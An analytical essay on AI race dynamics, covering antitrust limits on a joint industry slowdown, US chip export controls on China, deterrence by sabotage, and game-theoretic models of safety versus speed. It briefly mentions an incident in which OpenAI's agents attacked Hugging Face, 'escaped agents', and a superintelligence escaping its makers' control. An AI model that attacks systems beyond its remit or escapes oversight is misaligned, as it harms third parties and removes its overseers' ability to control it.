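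Almost all the evidence is public. Stan reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the offer and the other executives' replies are the acceptance. The plaintiffs also say the companies knew the risk, since Amodei wrote that they needed a waiver and Altman went ahead without one. They trace the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

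That statement suggests that the companies wanted a joint slowdown, as the plaintiffs say, but it is also the companies' best explanation of why they would want one for honest reasons.

The public evidence leaves large gaps. "We should slow down" is an opinion about the industry, and Altman could hold it without promising Amodei anything. The executives' replies would need to commit their companies to something, such as a delay or a limit on computing power. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, had received specific terms and carried them out. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs here, but it could also describe lawful safety research. The plaintiffs in the memory-chip case have the reverse problem, because they can point to production cuts but must persuade a court to infer the agreement.

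Another difficulty is that OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face. To recover damages, subscribers would have to show that the companies would have released better models sooner without the agreement, and estimate what those models would have been worth to them. The request for a waiver may not help them much either, because American law generally protects people who petition the government, even when they are competitors acting together to reduce competition. That protection would cover asking for an exemption, but not acting as if the government had granted it.

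The parties first disputed whether SpaceXAI had to stay in the case. The company invoked arbitration, which would have moved its part of the dispute from the court to a private arbitrator, and the subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the company from the suit. That ruling did not decide whether the four companies had an agreement or whether a slowdown would be legal.

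### Moats and cartels

Republican and Democratic competition officials have mostly been suspicious of the idea of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that leading companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. The combination matters to his objection, because a slowdown that bound only the leaders would help everyone else catch up. But if regulation also imposed expensive tests on newcomers, while an exemption let the leaders agree on their plans, the leaders could keep their position more easily.

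David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, went further, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly and calling the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". These accusations are about motives, which are hard to check from outside because a sincere executive and a cynical one could ask for the same waiver. It is more useful to look at what the waiver would permit and who could inspect the companies while they used it.

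Other officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same years, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered to meet with any leading developer that had a concern, according to Mondaq. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies they could normally share technical information about cyberattacks.

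Woodward's department is reportedly considering similar guidance for AI. Companies can also ask the department for a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. These options would probably cover warnings about a model's weaknesses or a jointly designed test. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle what companies may agree about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which matter most for racing.

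### The case for a waiver

Roger Alford, formerly the second most senior official in the Antitrust Division, says the companies made their request because they don't want to disarm alone while their rivals advance at full speed. Khan and Kanter's position doesn't address this worry. A company can lawfully test a model for another six months by itself, but it may lose its customers to a competitor that tests for one month. It might accept the delay if it knew the competitor would wait too, but antitrust law makes it risky for companies to give each other that assurance.

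Antitrust law protects buyers from paying too much or getting too little, but an AI disaster could mostly hurt people who had bought nothing. A judge who was convinced that a slowdown would save lives might still have to treat this as irrelevant, as the Supreme Court did with the safety of the engineers' buildings. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that courts can take safety into account because a catastrophe would destroy output, so an agreement to prevent one increases output. He thinks the ancillary restraints doctrine protects such agreements. He may be right, but a company would take a large risk by relying on this argument before a court had accepted it.

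Guidance from Woodward would tell companies how federal officials intended to use their discretion, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Only Congress can create a new exemption. Woodward also may not stay to apply the guidance, because President Trump in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

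Suppose that 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury in an antitrust suit finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth a tenth less. They paid $4.8 billion in that time, so they lost $480 million, which the court would triple to $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that sincerely expected a catastrophe ought to be willing to pay that much. The other consequences may deter executives more. Price fixers can go to prison under the Sherman Act, and an investigation can last for years and require millions of pages of documents. A judge could also order the companies to stop coordinating, so they could lose the agreement as well as the money.

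Congress could make a waiver much narrower than critics fear by letting companies agree only on tests and pauses, for a fixed period, with officials present and a ban on discussing prices or customers. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor comparable voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It isn't clear that a slowdown in AI would qualify, but the Act shows that companies can be supervised while they have an exemption.

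### The carmakers' agreement

A European case supports both sides. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, about a billion dollars, over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had held legitimate technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue, but they also reached an understanding about the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should go between refills. In effect they agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission punished them for limiting technical development, even though they had not fixed car prices.

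Critics of a waiver see this as what happens when engineers from rival companies meet to discuss safety and their employers realize that caution is expensive. AI companies could do the same by agreeing on a standard test and agreeing that none of them would do more than it requires. Alford similarly warns that AI companies could be accused of manipulating quality if they collectively agreed not to deploy safety measures. An exemption would therefore have to let companies agree on a minimum level of caution while leaving each free to exceed it.

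But the carmakers' agreement kept their cars dirtier, while Amodei's would hold back capability to make models safer. A better comparison for him is the deal that Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made with California in 2019 to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Antitrust Division investigated that deal too and closed the case a few months later without taking action, but the companies still had to defend themselves.

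### When the common power blocks the agreement

The United States and China could agree to limit the training of AI models, and no subscriber could sue them for it, but they would have trouble making each other keep the agreement. American companies live under a common power, a government whose courts could enforce a promise to slow down, but those courts won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Companies that made such a contract would have to trust each other, as states must. If Musk promised Altman to hold back a model and then released it, Altman would probably have no remedy, and both companies could be taken to court and penalized for the promise itself.

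As Kanter replied, safety work is already lawful, which removes part of this difficulty. Companies can share warnings, design tests together, give evaluators access and pause on their own. If a shared test shows that a new model is dangerous, several developers may separately decide to delay. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about a slowdown instead of about developing common safety procedures that happened to delay releases. Some of Amodei's checkpoints might survive antitrust review as safety procedures, especially if an independent body set them. But lawful safety work still leaves each company free to go ahead while another waits, so it does more to inform companies about dangers than to keep them from racing.

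The stronger reply is that the government could impose the limit itself. Companies don't break the Sherman Act by obeying a statute that requires them all to test for six months. A statute would also bind Meta, which stayed out of Amodei's plan, and any newcomer. Amodei had asked for legislation first. In June 2026 he announced a legislative proposal on testing the most capable models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

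Antitrust law therefore impedes agreements between AI companies to slow down. Such agreements matter because they could substitute for regulation that the government has declined to impose. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the White House Accord he signed later that month does not address the pace of AI development. Hobbes distrusted leagues of subjects because people protected by a sovereign do not need them. That reason is weaker when the sovereign could protect people but has chosen not to, although even then Hobbes would hardly have wanted merchants to write their own rules.

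An exemption would also help show why the companies hurry. If Congress granted one and the companies then tested their models for longer, competition among them probably caused much of the racing. If they still refused to slow down because of DeepSeek or Alibaba, rivalry with China would look more important. Amodei's plan suggests a mixed result, since he wants American companies to wait for one another while keeping their lead over China.

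## Rivalry between the United States and China without a common power

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have stag than anything else. But a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit will at least eat, while the others will get nothing. So each hunter stays only if he trusts the others to stay. Jervis compared disarming to hunting the stag and arming to chasing a rabbit.

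### How anarchy is said to produce racing

Trust is harder between states partly because nobody enforces their agreements. If China secretly broke an agreement to limit the computing power developers use to train models, the United States could only retaliate, perhaps by exceeding the limit too. By then, China might have the better model.

How much this matters depends on how badly cheating would hurt the victim. Jervis thought international life was less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature because states are harder to kill than people, and he quoted Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. If a Chinese lead of six months meant only lost customers, the United States could wait, but if it meant that China could disable American missiles, waiting might be fatal. Jervis found a similar disagreement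 in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

States are also uncertain about each other's intentions. Jervis pointed out that even a government that is peaceful now can't bind its successors. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let the American chip designer Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did, but a Chinese company that relied on American chips would still have to worry about what Trump's successor might do.

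States also distrust each other because they care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that even when a deal would benefit both sides, insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power, Chinese companies have 20, and Nvidia sells China 10 more. Both countries benefit, but the American advantage falls from 5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. Trump's position on Blackwell, a more advanced line of Nvidia chips, follows this logic. He would sell them to China only once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that how much a state worries about a rival's gains depends on whether the rival could profit from using them militarily, which helps explain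 why Washington minds Chinese computing power more than Japanese.

Finally, states face the security dilemma. Jervis noted that bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy that protects a country's shipping can also raid another country's coast. Similarly, an agency that uses an AI model to find and fix software flaws in American power stations could also use it to break into Chinese ones.

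Jervis thought the dilemma was worst, or "doubly dangerous", when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When the weapons look alike but defence is easier, two states can often both be safe, and he thought most of history had been like that. AI models that find software flaws clearly can't be classed as either offensive or defensive. It is less clear whether they make attack or defence easier. A defender can search its own code first, but many hospitals and utilities are slow to install patches.

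### Chip controls as protection and as containment

The United States began its main effort to restrict China's AI computing power on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, citing military uses among other dangers. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

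Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips and so fell under the limit. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government got 25%.

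In November 2026 Washington restricted access again, this time for Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

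The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on to China. It exempts American companies there if exporters report the shipments. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a loophole that let users get around existing restrictions by using chips remotely. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar, described it as part of a policy of "technological containment" in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*,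 an article in the state-run Global Times.

The chip controls protect the United States by holding China back, so Beijing isn't simply misreading a defensive measure. In Jervis's typical case, a state threatens its rival unintentionally while protecting itself. But Morrison Foerster, an American law firm with no reason to repeat Chinese complaints, says that the controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for "military and civilian purposes". American officials may sincerely fear Chinese military AI, but they can't restrict it this way without also restricting Chinese medical research and chatbots, because all of them run on the same chips.

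The controls have hurt Chinese AI companies and helped Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6% at their lowest. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

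China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them. When the United States cut off that supply, Huawei, which designs the leading Chinese alternative, gained customers it would have struggled to win. In 2023, Huawei and SMIC surprised American officials with a phone whose processor was more advanced than many had expected under the controls. SMIC still lacks the best manufacturing machines, which the Dutch company ASML cannot sell to China, so the controls have not necessarily failed. But SMIC's progress shows that they become less effective over time, because each year of restrictions gives China more reason to build the industry that would make them useless.

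It is harder to tell whether the controls make developers less careful. If the controls lengthen the American lead, American companies can take longer to test their models. But a Chinese company with few chips has a reason to use them for training instead of safety tests, and to hurry if it expects the next rule to cut off the chips it rents.

### Spying, copying and sabotage

Theft of AI technology leads to a trial only when the authorities can arrest the thief. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while setting up a company in China, but he was still in California, where he could be arrested. International law has no clear general ban on governments spying on each other in peacetime.

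Distillation is harder to classify as theft. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of that model's abilities without seeing its parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models, and copying another company's answers may break its terms of service without being theft. A court could settle the dispute if both companies were American. Anthropic can close accounts used by a company in Hangzhou and ask the US government for help, but it would struggle to collect damages. Successful copying also shortens the American lead, which probably gives American developers another reason to hurry.

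*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states keep the peace without a court through a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because each state knows this, none should make the attempt. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

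The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come earlier, while spies are still guessing what a training run will produce. Chinese officials might see a run that OpenAI intended for a commercial product as a bid for dominance, and OpenAI might not know in advance what the model could do. The threat of sabotage also gives a government reasons to finish quickly, hide the work or divide it among many sites. If each attack could delay a project by only a few weeks, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, risking war each time.

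### The Manhattan Trap

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the danger of attack will restrain states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already used the same danger to argue that a state shouldn't want to race for superintelligence at all. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They argue against people who want the United States to build it first in a national effort like the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb.

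They accept two premises of this plan and use them to argue against it. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If either were false, the United States would have much less reason to race.

But if both premises are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it might win. The second premise rules out China not understanding, and Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. If China thought it might win, the race would be so close that nobody had time for caution. Good security might not help either, because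 China would have more reason to attack if its spies could not get in and help it keep up by copying.

Even if the United States finished building an AI system that could defeat every army, the system could defeat its makers too if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that sudden progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the system did obey, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, and could stage a coup that ended the democracy the race was meant to protect from China.

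Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. These are the values they give to each outcome for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

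The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the rival holds back. A government that trusted its engineers and expected to win without a war might assign 9 instead. It would then hold back only if it saw more than a 50% chance that its rival was holding back. At 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the government races whatever it expects its rival to do.

In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman answer that the risks of war and domestic tyranny make racing worse than the example suggests. That may be true, but their argument then depends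 on how leaders estimate these risks, and leaders who want to race will be tempted to underestimate them.

The danger of a coup may be the least effective deterrent to racing. A coup would harm the country, but the people who decide whether to race might be the ones who would gain power. China's leaders have even less reason to fear losing a liberal democracy, because they don't govern one.

Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to need huge data centres that satellites can see. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside a data centre are answering customers or training a dangerous model. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that verification would be harder if developers could train across many sites or with far fewer chips. They also think controlling AI in general is unlikely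 to work because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. If companies reach superintelligence by improving their ordinary products, states may have no separate project to ban.

The argument still works against the claim that superintelligence would be all-powerful and that the United States can therefore safely get it first. It also includes a possibility that people leave out when they ask only whether the United States or China will win the AI race, namely that neither country builds superintelligence. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 with the same omission. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but left out the possibility that neither would build one.

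But the argument describes little of what the two governments have done so far. A US administration that was sure superintelligence would decide the fate of nations would hardly have allowed H200 chips to be sold to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Most of the present rivalry is over general economic and military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman say a state can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

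### Critics of the anarchy premise

Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), argued that states can form a society without a government above them when they recognise common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules, such as those that protect diplomats. China's response to the November rule partly fits this picture. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but it also complained that the United States had departed from a consensus between the two presidents and asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If Bull is right, the two countries could develop customs for AI without a world government, such as warning each other about escaped agents. Their agreement to improve communication about AI risks could be a start; The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness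 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists it among the results of earlier Trump–Xi meetings. But diplomatic immunity rests on generations of practice, and no such custom yet governs how carefully a country's developers must test a model.

Alexander Wendt argued against Waltz in a 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, that anarchy doesn't by itself make states fear each other. Their fear depends on how they have learned to regard one another. In a later essay he pointed out that Americans find 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones. Similarly, Washington doesn't treat Google DeepMind's laboratory in London as a danger, although no common power stands over Britain and the United States. For AI, this implies that officials who keep calling the relationship between the United States and China a race help to make it one, and that years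 of restraint could make it something else. Warmth between leaders is not enough, however. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Xi met Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen, yet the chip rule took effect on the day of their talks. Governments also have to act while they are unsure how their rivals regard them.

Robert Keohane accepted that states are selfish, but argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that they can still cooperate if institutions give them information about each other and make a reputation for cheating harmful. They can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation. The United States and China did something like this without a formal institution. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing to American industry. American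 officials complained that Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly, and then Washington issued the November rule. China could still restore its suspended ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony.

Jervis, in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, said that realists and scholars like Keohane disagree less about how much conflict exists than about how much of it is unnecessary, given that states seek security. Keohane's account suggests that much of the conflict over chips and AI incidents is unnecessary, because both countries will need each other's cooperation again. It gives less reason for hope about superintelligence if the first state to build it could no longer be punished. Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons changed how states protect themselves but left them in anarchy. A decisive AI might end anarchy by making its owner the common power, and a state that feared this would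 not be much reassured that cheating would damage its rival's reputation.

In a 1991 critique of the assumption of anarchy, Helen Milner doubted that domestic and international politics differ as sharply as Waltz supposed. She argued that authority can be weak inside a country and strong across borders, and that states' dependence on each other matters as much as the lack of a government above them. American AI policy illustrates this. The government now regulates how many chips a data centre in Malaysia may rent to a Chinese company, but it doesn't tell OpenAI how long to test a model in California. It can regulate the Malaysian data centre because other countries depend on American technology, much as American manufacturers depend on Chinese minerals.

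Milner's view also helps explain the timing of the November rule. Anarchy was the same in December 2025, when Trump approved sales of the H200, as it was eleven months later. Most of the changes in between were in Washington. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned, and members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of laxity. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule it was issuing. Chen, the scholar who called the policy containment, blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" for it. The lack of a common power gives Americans a lasting reason to worry about Chinese AI, but domestic politics strongly influenced when they acted on it.

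## A worked model of companies racing inside states that are racing

In a formal model, a theorist can remove one rivalry and keep the other, which nobody can do with real companies and governments. But many models of the AI race contain only one kind of competitor, so a theorist would have to extend them to put companies inside states.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weak team can beat a stronger one by taking less care. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

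A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or choose complete safety if that value exceeds 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

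Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

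Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If *μ* is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who check whether China is keeping an agreement would also learn how close its developers are. If the agreement collapsed, that knowledge could make the race worse. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build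 the trust an agreement needs.

### Domestic and foreign enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team has the same level of enmity towards every other team, although a footnote suggests letting the level vary. This is easy to do when all capabilities are public.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s* and a rival trails it in capability by *Δ*. To win, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to undercut it.

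A leader with both domestic and foreign rivals is held to the lower of two safety limits. Suppose the domestic rival is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.4, which allows a safety level of 0.5. The foreign rival is 0.4 behind but has an enmity of 1, which allows only 0.4. The foreign rival therefore sets the limit, even though it is twice as far behind. Removing it would raise the leader's safety level only to 0.5, the domestic rival's limit, while removing the domestic rival alone would change nothing. The leader would choose complete safety only if both were gone.

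Diplomacy could change which rival limits safety. If better relations halved the foreign rival's enmity to 0.5, its limit on safety would rise to 0.8, and the domestic rival's lower limit would then apply.

Enmity is probably lower between companies under one government than between hostile states, because a losing company can buy the winner's product and its engineers can join the winner. But this is only a tendency, and Elon Musk may well mind an OpenAI victory more than DeepSeek's engineers would. A foreign company's enmity also depends on whether it is competing for customers or on behalf of its government.

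### A fine imposed by two governments

*Racing to the Precipice* has no government that could punish a careless team. To add one, take two countries with two AI companies each. Each government decides whether to fine companies for racing, and then each company decides whether to race against its domestic competitor. These payoffs to a company are invented:

| | Competitor is careful | Competitor races |
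|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race and pay a fine of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Solving such a game means working backwards from the companies' choice, because the governments can predict it. Without a fine, racing is what game theorists call the dominant choice: a company does better by racing whether its competitor is careful (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. With a fine, care becomes the dominant choice (3 against 2, or 1 against 0).

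Any fine above 1 would be enough, and nobody pays it. The companies are better off with the fine than without it, so an AI company can sincerely ask for regulation even if it races in the meantime.

Now suppose governments face the same payoffs. A government that fines racing makes its companies careful, so fining counts as being careful and refusing to fine counts as racing. If both fine, each country gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2. A country that refuses alone gets 4, and one that fines alone gets 1. Each country does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so neither government fines and all four companies race, although each company has a sovereign that could stop it at any time.

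Nobody can fine the governments, but they may be able to discipline each other if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each fines its companies until the other refuses to, and after that never fines again. A government that refuses gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Refusing leaves it no better off overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This is a numerical version of Keohane's argument for cooperation under anarchy, and like his it fails if refusing once could win the whole contest.

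The result also depends on how bad it is to be careful alone. Change two of the governments' payoffs, so that refusing alone and fining alone are both worth 2.5:

| | Other government fines | Other government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3 | 2.5 |
| Refuse | 2.5 | 2 |

Fining is now the dominant strategy for both governments, because each is better off making its own companies careful whatever the other does. They still have no common power above them and still don't trust each other, but neither needs to trust the other to choose fining.

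These payoffs would make sense if accidents mostly harmed the country that caused them. A government that alone refused to fine would get more capable AI sooner, but also more failures in its own banks and hospitals. A government that fined alone would fall somewhat behind but avoid those failures, and might later buy or copy what the other country had built.

The kind of game the governments are in depends on what each would get by refusing alone and by fining alone. If refusing alone is worth more than 3 and fining alone less than 2, they are in the original trap. If refusing alone is worth less than 3 and fining alone less than 2, they are in the stag hunt that Katzke and Futerman describe, and each will fine if it trusts the other to. If refusing alone is worth more than 3 and fining alone more than 2, each wants the other to be the one that fines.

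So people who disagree about whether the United States should regulate its AI companies before China does may disagree about accidents rather than China. Someone who expects accidents to be rare, or to happen mostly elsewhere, will put the value of fining alone near 1, while someone who expects American accidents to hurt Americans will put it higher. Evidence about accidents could therefore change American policy without a treaty. However, the payoffs treat each government as a single person who knows what is good for the country, which leaves out the win-sets that determine what a real government can get accepted at home.

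### How much testing a lead can buy

The further ahead a company is of its rivals, the longer it can test a model and still release first. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer releases it at once, and that every 8 weeks of testing halves this risk. After *t* weeks of testing, the risk is 20% × (1/2)^(*t*/8). Suppose also that the developer wants to release first, so it tests for exactly as long as its lead lasts.

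| Weeks of testing | Accident risk | Rivals that have to wait too |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.9% | None |
| 17 | 4.6% | Domestic |
| 52 | 0.2% | Domestic and foreign |

Here the developer is 7 weeks ahead of its nearest domestic rival and 17 weeks ahead of its nearest foreign one. Without a government rule, it tests for 7 weeks. If its government makes every domestic company test for 17 weeks, the developer can do so without being overtaken, and the accident risk falls by more than half. The rule adds 10 weeks of testing, the difference between its foreign and domestic leads.

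After 17 weeks, the foreign rival can release first. A government that wants a year of testing, the low end of the extra year or two Amodei asked for, must therefore either persuade the foreign rival to wait or accept losing the lead. If the foreign rival is as close behind the leader as the domestic one, a domestic rule adds no testing time before a rival can release.

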